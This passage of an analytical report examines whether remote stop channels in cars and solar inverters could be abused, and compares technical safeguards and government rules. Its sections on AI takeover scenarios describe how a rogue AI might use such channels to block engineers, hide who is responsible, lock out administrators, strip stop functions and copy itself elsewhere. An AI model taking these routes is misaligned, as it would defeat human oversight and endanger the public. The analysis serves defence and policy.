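Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He argues that if these copies worked together, they could earn money, recruit human allies and set up sites where people could not switch them off.

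Karnofsky's argument treats hacking as one of several tools and does not depend on cars or solar panels, but remote channels would make two of its steps easier. Control of vehicles could help the AI systems protect and supply their sites, and the threat of a shutdown could discourage people from attacking them. The argument also assumes that the AI copies would cooperate against humans. The Hugging Face agents are weak evidence for that. According to AND Magazine, 1,206 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, but they were cooperating on a test, not against humans.

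*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that an AI could wipe out humanity only with great difficulty. The AI would have to pursue that aim, control key physical systems, keep working without human maintenance, and deceive or persuade people while avoiding detection. Remote channels would give it some of the physical control, but they would not help it survive without people, and using them openly would make the AI easier to detect.

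In 2025 RAND also published the results of its Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants played senior US officials during a wave of attacks by AI systems that reached physical infrastructure. It was unclear at first who was responsible, and the players' response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, a human group or the AI itself. The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, but it is useful evidence of how officials might respond. Uncertainty over who was responsible could give an AI more time than the disruption caused by the stopped machines.

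In the best-known published scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI systems hardly need remote disablement. In its darker ending, they get control of the machines mainly because people hand it over. Governments give the systems more and more authority because they are useful and appear loyal. The systems oversee the construction of a large robot economy and wait until it can sustain itself before killing most people with biological weapons.

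Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He expects that society could come to depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. The danger would come during a war, cyberattack or natural disaster, when some systems stop behaving as intended and others follow. Of these arguments, Christiano's fits connected fleets best, because it starts from many machines failing at once and does not require a single AI with a plan.

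These authors disagree about how an AI would take control, but none treats stopping cars or inverters as the decisive step. The more modest concern is that remote channels could give an AI time, bargaining power or physical reach that it would otherwise have to gain on its own.

### An AI needs the same electricity

AI models run in data centres, which take most of their power from the grid. An AI that blacked out a continent would soon shut itself down, since backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. It would also need people to deliver more fuel, replace broken chips and repair the cooling. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to avoid a general collapse until robots could do that work. The AI systems in *AI 2027* wait in this way.

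The objection that an AI would cut off its own power is much weaker against a limited attack. The Iberian blackout hardly affected the rest of Europe, so an AI running in another country could cause a similar one without losing power. Stopping cars or tractors would not cut its power, and neither would threatening a blackout, although people might doubt the threat if they knew the AI would lose power too.

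The objection also assumes that the AI tries to preserve itself. A model working for a human attacker may have no such aim, and the attacker may not care what happens to it. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents enlisted others to stop running on purpose, so that the rest could learn from the result. AND Magazine reports that the agents called this accepting "permadeath". It would therefore be a mistake to rely on every AI protecting its power supply as carefully as a person would.

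### Disablement reveals the attacker

If millions of machines stopped at once, the maker and governments would investigate, and an AI that had been hiding would probably lose its access. A cautious AI would therefore have the same reason as a government to save a mass shutdown for a decisive moment.

But visible damage doesn't always reveal who caused it. In October and November 2026, attackers remotely changed the temperatures of supermarket fridges and freezers in several countries. *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) reports that the November wave affected at least nine countries. According to Outlook India's *From France To Sweden*, no political group had claimed responsibility and nobody had demanded a ransom. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos saw two plausible culprits, a state demonstrating its abilities and a lone hacker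 with personal reasons. These would call for very different responses.

There is no public evidence that an AI carried out the refrigeration attacks, but they show how little a victim may know even when the damage is obvious and investigators can examine the equipment. An attack by an AI could be even harder to attribute if it used stolen accounts and rented servers, because investigators would have to identify both the model and whoever was running it, if anyone was.

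A smaller attack might look like an accident. Porsche owners in Russia and robotaxi passengers in Wuhan had sudden failures without a clear public explanation. An AI could cause a similar failure as a test without anyone suspecting it. A nationwide stoppage across several brands would be much harder to pass off as an accident, so the objection is stronger for larger attacks.

### People repair machines

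Mechanics and owners can often restore a disabled machine by hand. In the refrigeration attacks, a butcher in Athens found that someone had changed the temperature settings on his equipment. A technician regained control in two hours, and the meat was unharmed, according to Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again*. The staff then turned off the Wi-Fi to keep the attacker out.

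In other shops, the goods warmed up before anyone could intervene, and the attacks spoiled tons of food at a cost of millions of euros. French investigators had blamed the first wave, in October, on old remote-control modules, some of which no longer received security updates. A few weeks later, attackers hit shops in other countries. Repairing one owner's machines did not protect other owners whose machines had the same weakness.

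Repair takes much longer if each machine has to go to a workshop. An attacker who still controls the maker's servers could also disable repaired machines again as soon as they reconnect.

People would almost certainly recover from one shutdown, so it would be a poor way to gain permanent control. But an AI system may need only a few days. Blocking the roads around a site or keeping engineers away from a data centre could be enough if it used that time to copy itself elsewhere.

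### Humans could use the same channels

If an AI were running a fleet of robotaxis or tractors, the owners might be able to stop the machines with the same commands, which is an advantage of remote control. Waymo suspended its service during the San Francisco power cut, though this took more than four hours.

Whoever controls the back end has the advantage. The Li Auto thieves locked owners out of their accounts, and an AI with administrators' access might do the same to a maker's staff. It could also use an update to remove the stop function from the machines. Doctorow's warning about tractors also applies here, since an AI that gained control first could use the same stop command against people that they could have used against it. Protecting the signing keys from the AI would help people keep control of updates, but many stop commands do not need a new signature.

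If an AI took control of a fleet's back end, people could still use physical means to stop the vehicles. Staff could cut the power to a charging depot, and police could block its exits. These measures are crude, but they do not depend on the back end. Without charging, the vehicles would end up stuck, like the Waymos that ran out of power in July 2026.

Stopping the AI itself could be much harder than stopping its fleet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer of RAND considered shutting down the internet worldwide, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the rogue one. He found serious problems with all three, including enormous harm to people and doubts about whether they would work. If the AI had copies in many data centres, they would keep running even if halting every robotaxi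 deprived it of some vehicles.

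## Which technical measures limit what one channel can do?

A remote channel can disable a fleet if a thief steals a signing key, an intruder takes over a server, the maker misuses its own access (perhaps because a government orders it to), or the maker releases faulty software. No single measure prevents all four. Dividing up the signing keys helps mainly against theft and break-ins, and sending updates out gradually helps mainly against faulty software. A measure can protect against misuse by the maker only if it works in the machine or at the owner's site and the maker cannot change it remotely.

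### How Uptane divides authority

The designers of Uptane, the update framework for vehicles, expect that someone will eventually break in. According to the Uptane standard, they want an attacker to have to compromise at least two parts of the update system to breach it. They therefore divide the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- **Root** signs the list of keys that the other roles may use, and can cancel a stolen key.
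- **Targets** signs the description of each software file.
- **Snapshot** signs a list of the descriptions that belong together, so that nobody can combine files from different releases that do not work together.
- **Timestamp** signs a short notice of whether anything new is available. The notice soon expires, so an attacker cannot hold a car on old software by repeating it.

The Image repository and the Director each have all four roles. The Director has to produce new instructions whenever a car requests them, so a program signs them with keys on a connected server. Only the Director's Root keys stay offline. In the Image repository, people sign most files, so they can keep the Root, Targets and supplier keys offline. Uptane's deployment guide allows offline keys to be stored even on a USB stick in a safe deposit box, as long as nobody can reach them from the repository.

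The guide recommends a threshold for the most powerful keys, meaning a minimum number of different keys that must sign. If there are eight administrators, at least five should have to sign a new Root list. The guide gives three of four as an example for the Image repository's Targets role.

Suppose each key has a 1 in 20 chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that thieves get at least three of four keys is then about 1 in 2,100, and the chance that they get at least five of eight is about 1 in 65,000. Real thefts are less independent, because administrators may keep their keys in the same building or use the same flawed software.

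The guide's minimum for suppliers is two keys, either of which can sign alone. This helps if a supplier loses a key, but it makes theft slightly easier, because a thief needs only one of the two. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing control rises from 5% to nearly 10%. The guide recommends requiring more signatures from suppliers with more controllers. Extra keys on the Director's server would add no protection against an intruder there, who could use all of them.

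### What an attacker gains from each key

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Director's online keys | Choose which approved files a car installs, including combinations that do not work together | Most controllers also check for the Image repository's approval |
| One supplier's keys | Sign harmful software for that supplier's controllers | The thief must also publish it in the Image repository and get the Director to select it |
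| Image repository's Targets keys | Approve harmful software for any controller | The Snapshot and Timestamp roles must sign too, and the Director must select the file |
| One repository's Root keys | Replace all the other keys of that repository | The other repository |
| Key of an outside time server | Make valid updates look expired, or old ones look current | Cars reject a time earlier than one they have already accepted |

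An intruder who controls the Director might also try to reinstall an old version with known security holes. To prevent this, each file can carry a release counter, and a controller then refuses any file with a lower number than its current one. The guide advises carmakers against keeping the counter fixed so that they can reinstall old versions themselves, because an intruder could then do the same.

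The small controllers that can check only one signature are the weakest point. They rely on the Director's description of a file and do not check the Image repository. An attacker who has the Director's Targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network could install anything on them. These controllers also have no fully secure way to replace a stolen key over the air.

After a break-in at the Director, the Root role can cancel the stolen keys within hours, but the guide still recommends having a dealer inspect each car and install new software. Recovery could therefore take months for a fleet of two million.

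Uptane is not designed to stop harmful code that enters software before anyone signs it. The standard does not cover a compromised build system or malware in a trusted package, and refers readers to other tools, such as in-toto, which checks the steps of software production. Software from a dishonest carmaker would also pass every Uptane check.

The standard allows more than two repositories, and a car can require signatures from all of them. A city could in principle run a third repository for its buses, which would then install only updates the city had signed. According to the guide, additional Image repositories take much more work. The bus maker would also write the software that enforces the rule, so the city would have to trust the maker at least once.

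Tangade and colleagues criticise Uptane for depending on central authorities. Their alternative changes how a car proves to the server its identity and what software it is running. The carmaker would still choose what to install, so the design does not protect against a dishonest carmaker either.

### What formal verification has proved

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has certain properties, whatever an attacker with defined abilities does. Hagen and colleagues used the program ProVerif to verify UniSUF, the update design from Chalmers and Volvo Cars. They assumed an attacker who controls all communication and can read, alter, insert and delay messages. They report that the software and keys stay secret, that a car accepts only genuine and unaltered files, that nobody can restore an earlier version, and that the steps happen in the right order.

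The proof applies to a model of UniSUF, so code that implements the design could still contain mistakes. It also assumes the car already has a trusted master certificate, so it does not cover an attacker who holds the key behind that certificate. The model's attacker can delay a message only for a limited time, which excludes someone who jams the connection permanently. The researchers argue from the design that every update eventually finishes, but ProVerif did not prove this. One of them also helped design UniSUF, so an independent search for flaws would be valuable.

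Outside analysts have already looked for flaws in Uptane. Hagen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Boureanu, who modelled version 2.0 on the assumption that attackers had taken over a repository or a controller, and reported several flaws to Uptane's maintainers. A later analysis by Lorch and others found six new weaknesses as well as all five that were already known. That suggests the method is thorough, though it cannot guarantee that no flaws remain.

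Even a perfect proof would show only that the car installs exactly what the maker signed, including any hidden stop function.

### Sending an update to a million vehicles

Faulty releases need a different remedy. Uptane's guide recommends testing new software on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the public. A staged rollout continues the test on a small part of the fleet. Suppose a maker has one million vehicles and sends an update in three waves, a day apart:

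| Time | Vehicles in this wave | Total with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 (1%) | 10,000 |
| One day later | 100,000 (10%) | 110,000 |
| Two days later | 890,000 (the rest) | 1,000,000 |

If the maker reacts at once, a fault that appears within hours reaches 10,000 of the million vehicles in this example, and one that takes 30 hours to appear reaches 110,000. But the maker has to notice the fault first. FCA US opened its investigation of the Jeep update four days after the first complaints, and by then all the vehicles in the example would have had the new software. Automatic fault reports from the cars and longer gaps between waves would help.

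When an update closes a security hole, longer gaps between waves leave vehicles exposed for longer. With a week between waves, 990,000 vehicles would remain vulnerable during the first week and 890,000 during the second. A maker might reasonably use short gaps for an urgent fix and long ones for a new feature. The choice of vehicles also matters, because a first wave of new cars in a warm country could fail to reveal a fault that affects old batteries in the cold.

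Releasing an update in waves does not catch code set to act after the last wave, however long the gaps between waves are. Testers might find a simple date trigger by setting the clock forward on a vehicle reserved for testing. They would probably miss code that waits for an outside signal or for the vehicle to reach a particular place, like the code researchers found in Newag trains.

An intruder who controls the rollout server can send an update to every vehicle at once, so the vehicles would have to enforce any delay themselves. If each one waited a random time of up to ten days before installing, only about 100,000 of a million vehicles would install the update on the first day, regardless of the server's instructions. DNV's study for SolarPower Europe recommends technical controls that prevent a maker from updating all its inverters at once, so that people have time to intervene.

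### Capping what one system can switch off

DNV points out that conventional power plants rarely exceed 1.5 GW and each has its own isolated controls, so nobody could switch off much more than that from one control room. DNV recommends a similar cap on the solar capacity that one system can control. A company could manage more, but only through separate systems with no shared weakness.

DNV does not specify how much capacity one system should be allowed to control. If the cap were 1.5 GW, Huawei would need 54 separate systems for the 80 GW that DNV assumes it can reach in Europe. With the inverters running at half power, an intruder would have to take over four of those systems to remove 3 GW, the size of Europe's fast reserve. The cap would give much less protection against a stolen signing key if all 54 systems accepted signatures made with that key. It would also give little protection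 against Huawei itself, which would run all the systems.

The best way to divide a fleet depends on the danger. For the grid's frequency, the total loss of power matters most, so giving each region its own system would help. For traffic and local voltage, the number of machines that stop in one place matters. If a carmaker gave New York its own server, an intruder on that server could still stop all of that maker's connected cars in Manhattan. In the simulation where 20 separate networks made citywide disruption unlikely, each network connected only some of the city's cars.

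DNV also proposes random delays for some commands, because a sudden, simultaneous loss is the worst case for the grid. Suppose someone orders inverters producing 6 GW to stop, and each waits a random time of up to ten minutes. The grid loses about 10 MW per second. After 30 seconds, when the fast reserve should be fully available, the loss is only 0.3 GW. The loss reaches 3 GW after about five minutes, which gives operators time to start other plants. Inverters that respond automatically to the grid's frequency could still do so instantly, since they do not need a remote command. But the delay has to be in a part of the inverter that an update cannot change, or harmful firmware could remove it.

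### Limits that the maker cannot change remotely

In NIST's guidance on small inverters, McCarthy and colleagues recommend that safety-critical control software accept updates only through a local interface on the inverter. An attacker would then need someone at every house to change that software. They do not specify whether starting and stopping count as safety-critical, so a manufacturer could follow the recommendation and still be able to switch inverters off remotely.

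McCarthy and colleagues also encourage makers to build inverters whose hardware cannot enter an unsafe state, even if an attacker controls the software. Circuit breakers that trip at a dangerous voltage or temperature are one example. DNV similarly recommends protective relays that work independently of the software. These devices can prevent fires and damage to appliances by switching the inverter off, but they cannot keep it running, so they don't protect against a mass shutdown.

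DNV proposes putting the functions that set an inverter's output in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that ordinary software cannot alter. It says that even a malicious firmware update would then leave those functions intact. This is true only if the maker cannot also update the isolated area. The change would probably require new hardware, so millions of installed inverters would not benefit.

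The ability to work offline protects a machine when a server fails or the machine's owner no longer trusts the server. This ability kept Enercon's turbines running. DNV wants the responsible operator to be able to cut all of an inverter's communications and switch it to an emergency mode with a predictable output. Grid operators could also use that mode when restoring power after a blackout.

Many inverters lack basic protections. NIST tested five against its seven guidelines for owners and installers, such as changing default passwords and turning off unused remote access, and only two could meet all seven. DNV's study for SolarPower Europe cites the same tests but says that only one of the five could log security events and only one could restore its settings from a backup. Both accounts cannot be right, because the seven guidelines include logging and backups. DNV may have used an earlier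 draft.

### A gateway that someone else runs

A local gateway could keep the maker from sending commands directly. In DNV's design, all communication with the inverter passes through a device managed by a regulated company, such as the grid operator or an aggregator. Only that company can start or stop the inverter or change its active and reactive power, and it may need the local grid operator's permission. The maker can still monitor the inverter and send software updates, but the company can suspend the maker's access in an emergency. In South Australia, the local network operator already owns such a gateway at each site.

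A gateway would stop a command from a maker's hacked server or from a dishonest maker, but not a harmful update that the company let through. DNV rejects an independent review of every release because it would be expensive, would delay security fixes and could miss well-hidden code. Ruter nevertheless intends to inspect updates before they reach its buses in Oslo. Inspecting updates this way may reveal a crude change and gives other operators time to discover a fault, but is unlikely to do more.

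DNV sees a use for independent access to the source code in a crisis. A foreign maker would deposit the code of its latest major version with a third party, which could release it if someone found a backdoor or if the EU came into conflict with the maker's country. Engineers could then check the software before reinstalling it from a backup.

The company that runs the gateways also becomes a target, and one that controls 10 GW would need the same cap as a manufacturer. Using small local operators would avoid this concentration, but they may not have the staff to run gateways. Germany has more than 800 small municipal utilities, and DNV thinks many could not manage the extra work. A gateway also cannot block commands that reach the inverter through a second connection, such as an undocumented cellular radio.

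### Giving the owner a veto

Owners could be required to approve each update on the machine itself. Few would be able to judge the software, but they would install it at different times, which would slow the spread of a faulty or malicious release. An intruder on the maker's server could not skip this step if the machine enforced it. A dishonest maker could still describe a harmful update as a routine fix.

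A manual switch that disconnects the radio is cruder and easier to trust, if it physically cuts the power or the antenna. A farmer could turn the radio off for the harvest and back on afterwards. A switch on the touchscreen would be much weaker, because it would rely on software to disconnect the radio.

| Measure | Stolen signing key | Captured server | Dishonest maker | Faulty release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
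| Uptane's separate keys | Strong | Strong, except for small controllers | None | None |
| Staged rollout run by the server | Little | None | None | Strong if the fault appears early |
| Random delay in the machine | Buys time | Buys time | Buys time if the maker cannot remove it | Buys time |
| Separate control systems | Little if they share a key | Strong | Little | Some, if they update at different times |
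| Hardware safety limits | Prevent damage, not shutdown | Prevent damage, not shutdown | Prevent damage, not shutdown | Prevent damage, not shutdown |
| Third-party gateway | Little once an update passes | Strong against commands | Strong against commands | Can hold back an update |
| Manual disconnect | Only before installation | Strong while off | Strong while off, except against installed code | Only before installation |

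### The cost of cutting the channel

The strongest reason to keep machines connected is that they all contain undiscovered flaws. McCarthy and colleagues advise owners to assume this of inverters. They recommend automatic updates, since owners who have to act may do so too late. They also recommend that owners or installers be able to turn automatic updates off where they are unsuitable. Uniform software helps the maker too. If owners choose among a dozen old versions, engineers have to test each fix on all of them, and some owners will keep a known flaw for years.

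Disconnecting inverters from remote control would also end the services they provide to the grid. SolarPower Europe argues that remote control becomes more important as solar supplies more of Europe's electricity. A country that disconnected all its inverters to prevent sabotage could make its grid harder to balance on sunny weekends.

Supporters of disconnection can reply that an isolated machine needs fewer urgent patches, because many flaws are dangerous only if an attacker can reach them. This is persuasive for a tractor that goes online once a month or an off-grid inverter, but less so for a car that still accepts nearby Bluetooth connections or an inverter that the grid operator needs to control. For the last two, it makes more sense to keep the connection and restrict what each party can do with it.

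Makers would accept these restrictions more easily if they could prepare patches faster. A maker that needs months to retest a controller's software will resist adding another week for inspection. Liu and colleagues propose small patches that sit beside the original software and affect only selected tasks, so engineers have less to retest. On their test board, an active patch took less than four millionths of a second to run. The method is still a prototype without safety certification, and makers would have to prepare their software for it in advance.

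Theft protection is the hardest feature to combine with an owner's veto, because a switch that lets the owner turn off the radio also lets a thief turn it off. Hiding the switch or protecting it with a code would help, though a professional thief may bring a jammer anyway. If the car instead refuses to start without a signal, the owner can't start it when the signal is lost, as happened to Porsche drivers in Russia.

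A carmaker could require two approvals for a theft lock, one from its own staff and one from the owner. This would stop an intruder on its servers from locking the fleet, and someone who stole an owner's account from locking the car without staff approval. But an owner who was asleep or had lost a phone along with the car could not approve the lock in time.

The maker could also be limited in how many lock commands it can issue. Cars could accept a lock command only if it was signed by a separate device that signs at most 100 a day. That may be enough to lock stolen cars, but an intruder would need about 27 years to lock a million vehicles. A dishonest maker could get around the limit by using several devices or changing the cars' software, unless an outside party held the device and had to approve such changes.

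## What have governments required or banned?

Few makers would let an outside party limit their remote access to their machines unless a law required it. Some governments exclude suppliers based on their location, ownership or place of manufacture. Others regulate the remote connection regardless of who made the machine, for example by setting rules for updates or cutting off the maker's direct access. Recent restrictions on inverters mostly exclude suppliers, while the main international rules for cars regulate the connection. Most of these rules do little about machines already in use.

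### Exclude the supplier or secure the channel?

Technical measures offer little protection against a dishonest manufacturer, so buyers have to trust the company. The company, however, may not be free to refuse its government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Seyfferth (2026), in *China Killswitch Auto*, notes that no Chinese law requires a kill switch in cars. But a government would not need such a law if it could order manufacturers to use the access they already have.

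Excluding suppliers is also easy to enforce, because a bank can check a supplier's name without inspecting its inverters. Erika Langerová, the Czech researcher who warned about inverter makers' cloud platforms, calls treating Chinese suppliers as high-risk "simply basic risk management, not protectionism" in PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026).

Supporters of rules on access and updates can answer that many of the known failures had little to do with Chinese makers. FCA US sent out the faulty Jeep update, the German company SMA had flaws that exposed its customers' inverters, and the attackers who cut off Enercon's turbines used an American company's network. Such rules would reduce all these risks, and governments can apply them to machines people already own and to makers in friendly countries. Ryan Davidson, a consultant at DNV, told PV Tech that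 the concern is not unique to Chinese inverters, since Europe also relies on American cloud and telecommunications infrastructure.

The better choice between excluding foreign makers and regulating how updates and remote commands are sent depends on the threat. Exclusion gives more protection against a foreign state directing a maker, but a maker's security matters much more than its nationality when the threat is thieves, faulty releases or a misaligned AI.

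### Brussels stops paying for Chinese inverters

In April 2026 the European Commission told EU lenders to stop financing projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers, meaning companies that a foreign state could direct or whose access to the equipment it could use. The guidance applies to companies under the jurisdiction, ownership or control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. In practice this means China, the only major supplier of renewable energy equipment among the four. The guidance also covers the converters in battery storage systems.

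This condition applies only to public money, so homeowners and private investors can still buy Chinese inverters. It matters because the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, financed about a fifth of the solar capacity the EU added in 2025.

A Commission spokesperson gave the dates in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*. Projects connected to the EU's grid, including those in neighbouring countries, qualified for a transition period if they were already in preparation, the Commission received notice of them by 1 May, and they went forward for a decision before 1 November. Projects elsewhere have until 15 April 2027 to phase out the suppliers. The Commission can make exceptions for delays of more than a year, or for overriding political or security reasons.

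The Commission kept the November deadline despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry, as Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported in September. Some companies still hope for individual exemptions, especially where slow permits delayed a project. Világgazdaság also reports that owners must gradually replace inverters in existing plants. That seems doubtful, because the Commission's dates apply to project funding, and a funding condition has little effect on a plant that is already paid for.

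The Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act would allow the EU to exclude high-risk suppliers from the grid even when no EU money is involved. The proposal does not name China. In September, *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) reported that a draft would target particular companies instead of countries of origin. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, according to pv magazine Deutschland's *ESMC-Dashboard* (2026).

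Naming individual suppliers would be fairer to companies with good security, and it would let a government act on evidence about one maker without excluding a whole country's industry. But if the reason for distrust is Chinese law, that reason applies to every company under that law. A list that named only Huawei would leave Sungrow with access to far more than 3 GW. Regulators would also have to check who makes each inverter, since the American company Sol-Ark sells inverters that Deye makes.

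### Keep the inverter, cut off the maker

Lithuania combines the two approaches. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law that lets owners keep Chinese inverters but forbids remote control of them by makers from countries that Lithuania considers a threat. The law covers solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kilowatts. New plants have had to comply since 1 May 2025, and existing ones had until 1 May 2026.

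This protects against a sudden stop command without making anyone replace working equipment. Like a gateway, it does not protect against harmful code in the maker's firmware or updates.

The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, took a milder step in September 2025, when it warned about products that send data to China or can be managed remotely from there, and named solar inverters among them. Operators of important systems must take the warning into account when they assess risks, but can keep the equipment if they can manage the risk. pv magazine reports that the agency also considers Chinese inverters in small power plants a potential threat. Households with rooftop panels don't do formal risk assessments, so for most owners of small plants the warning is only advice.

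China appears to rely on rules on remote access and updates. Besides the 2019 scheme that reportedly bars remote control of devices in its grid, its energy regulator issued rules in 2015 that bar equipment makers, including Chinese ones, and other outside companies from connecting remotely to power stations' control systems. In 2025 China began requiring carmakers to file OTA updates with the authorities before releasing them.

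The Chinese rules are evidence that a country can use connected equipment on a huge scale without giving its makers direct control. They also weaken the claim that such limits are hostile to Chinese companies, which already face them at home. But China has large state-owned grid companies that can run the equipment themselves, whereas many of Germany's municipal utilities would struggle to do so.

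### The American ban on foreign-built inverters

The United States went further than the EU and restricted inverters from every other country. The communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added "foreign-produced power inverters" to its Covered List on 28 July 2026, a day after receiving a security assessment from a group of government agencies convened by the White House. The list contains equipment that those agencies consider an unacceptable risk to national security.

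Listing prevents a new model from getting the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), companies may still import and sell models that already have authorisation, and owners may keep using them. The ban also does not affect sales to the federal government, even though it is based on national security.

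On 20 August the FCC narrowed the ban to inverters that can feed the grid, because the failure of an off-grid inverter has only local effects. The ban also covers inverters built to accept a communication part, so selling that part separately may not exempt them, according to the law firm Steptoe in *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*.

An inverter counts as domestic if it qualifies for a US manufacturing tax credit, or if it is built in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The law firm Stoel Rives notes in *It Happened* that the ban covers a US-branded inverter built abroad but may not cover one that a foreign-owned company builds in the United States.

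So the ban is a poor match for fears about foreign manufacturers. A Chinese-owned company that built its inverters in Texas with enough American parts might be able to sell them and update them from China, while a German company that built its inverters in Germany would need special permission. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the ban as formally neutral between countries but widely understood to target Chinese technology. The government's other stated reason, the lack of a secure domestic supply, better explains why the test is where the inverters and their parts are made, since a US factory gives the country a source of spare parts even if it does not change who can send commands.

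Makers can apply for conditional approval from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) or the Department of Homeland Security. Applicants must disclose who owns the company, where the parts and firmware come from and who is responsible for updates, and present a plan to move production to the United States. The decision therefore takes into account who controls a product's software as well as where the product is made. But the FCC's materials do not explain how much weight the answers about software carry relative to the place of manufacture, according to SunSpec Alliance's *What Manufacturers Need to Know Now* (2026).

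Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists the first inverter makers to win approval, including the American companies GE Grid Solutions, Dynapower and Bloom Energy, Spain's Power Electronics, and a Spanish subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi. By late November, 71 companies had approvals for inverters, drones, routers or robots, and the average review took 24 days, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). The FCC says these companies have promised $4.4 billion of investment. The short reviews limit the damage to supply, but 24 days is not long to examine firmware thoroughly.

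The FCC's rules would normally prohibit updates to equipment on the list. The agency waived this prohibition until at least 1 January 2029 for inverters that were already authorised, as Steptoe's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters to the Covered List* explains. The waiver lets owners get fixes for known security holes, but it also lets makers that the government distrusts keep sending new firmware to inverters across the country.

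### Chinese cars in America and near army bases

The US Department of Commerce issued a rule for connected vehicles in January 2025. From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell new passenger cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from a supplier that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. The ban on these suppliers' connectivity hardware, such as telematics units, begins with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year.

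Starting with model year 2027, the United States bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling connected cars there, even cars they build in the country. Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by the Chinese group Geely, warned in 2024 that the proposed rule would stop it from selling even the cars it builds in South Carolina. The inverter ban might treat such a factory differently.

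The vehicle rule addresses remote access more directly than the inverter ban, because it removes Chinese and Russian suppliers from the part of the car that communicates with the outside world. However, its software ban leaves out firmware that mainly runs a single piece of hardware, and the rule does not cover Chinese-made brake or battery controllers. Suppliers may also keep using software written before 17 March 2026 if no Chinese or Russian company maintains it after that date.

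The rule does not cover vehicles above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it excludes most trucks and buses. The Commerce Department planned a separate rule for those. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the government had paused a proposed ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents.

Several militaries have restricted certain cars on or near their bases. China barred Teslas from military compounds in 2021 because of their cameras. In April 2025 the British press reported that drivers at some sensitive sites, including the air base RAF Wyton, had to park cars with Chinese parts at least two miles away. Poland's army banned Chinese-built cars from its protected sites in February 2026.

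These limits are mainly aimed at spying and do very little against mass disablement, because a car that has to park two miles from an air base could still block the road to it if it were disabled remotely.

### Rules for every maker

Two UN regulations are the most developed rules for the channels that carry remote commands and updates to vehicles. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022 and to all new vehicles within its scope since July 2024. A carmaker has to show an approval authority that it can find and manage cybersecurity risks over the life of its vehicles, including risks from suppliers. It must also monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through back-end servers, stolen signing keys and carmaker staff abusing their access.

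Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates, in addition to the protections for drivers during installation. The maker must record which software each vehicle type should have and check whether an update affects functions that needed approval.

These rules cost European makers money too. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because redesigning an old model to meet the cybersecurity rules was not worthwhile. But the rules rely on the carmaker being honest. They don't ban remote stop functions or limit how many vehicles one server may reach. A new Yutong bus would normally have needed approval under these rules to be sold in Norway, but Ruter still concluded that Yutong could in theory stop it.

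The United States keeps Chinese software out of new cars, but it does not apply the UN regulations. Its federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary, so General Motors and Tesla do not have to meet a comparable security standard.

For inverters, the most important general law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027. It requires makers of connected products to design them securely and to fix flaws, normally for at least five years. Where appropriate, automatic security updates must be on by default, but users must be able to turn them off. The Act may therefore lead more owners to accept remote updates, which help protect inverters from outside attackers but not from a dishonest maker.

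Inverters are not on the Act's list of products that need a stricter assessment, so manufacturers can generally assess their own. Many inverters last ten years or more, so some could go without updates for half their lives.

Governments can also attach conditions to contracts. According to Világgazdaság, companies that bid in renewable energy auctions must now meet cybersecurity criteria, including rules on where they handle operating data from the grid.

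### What the bans cost and who gains

The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in November 2026 that the EU's funding rule would affect more than 21 GW of European demand for solar inverters between 2027 and 2030. pv magazine Deutschland's *Wood Mackenzie* (2026) reports a further 13 GW for storage. pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026) reports that the consultancy expects solar and storage installations across the EU to be 3% lower over those years. The headline gives a cut of up to 6%, which may be the figure for the worst-affected countries.

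Wood Mackenzie expects a cut of at least 5% in Central and Eastern Europe, where more projects depend on EU money and Chinese companies have built strong sales and repair networks, according to Energy Global. The consultancy spoke to or surveyed more than 30 suppliers, developers and associations. Some of them have an interest in stressing the difficulties, so the estimate may be a little high.

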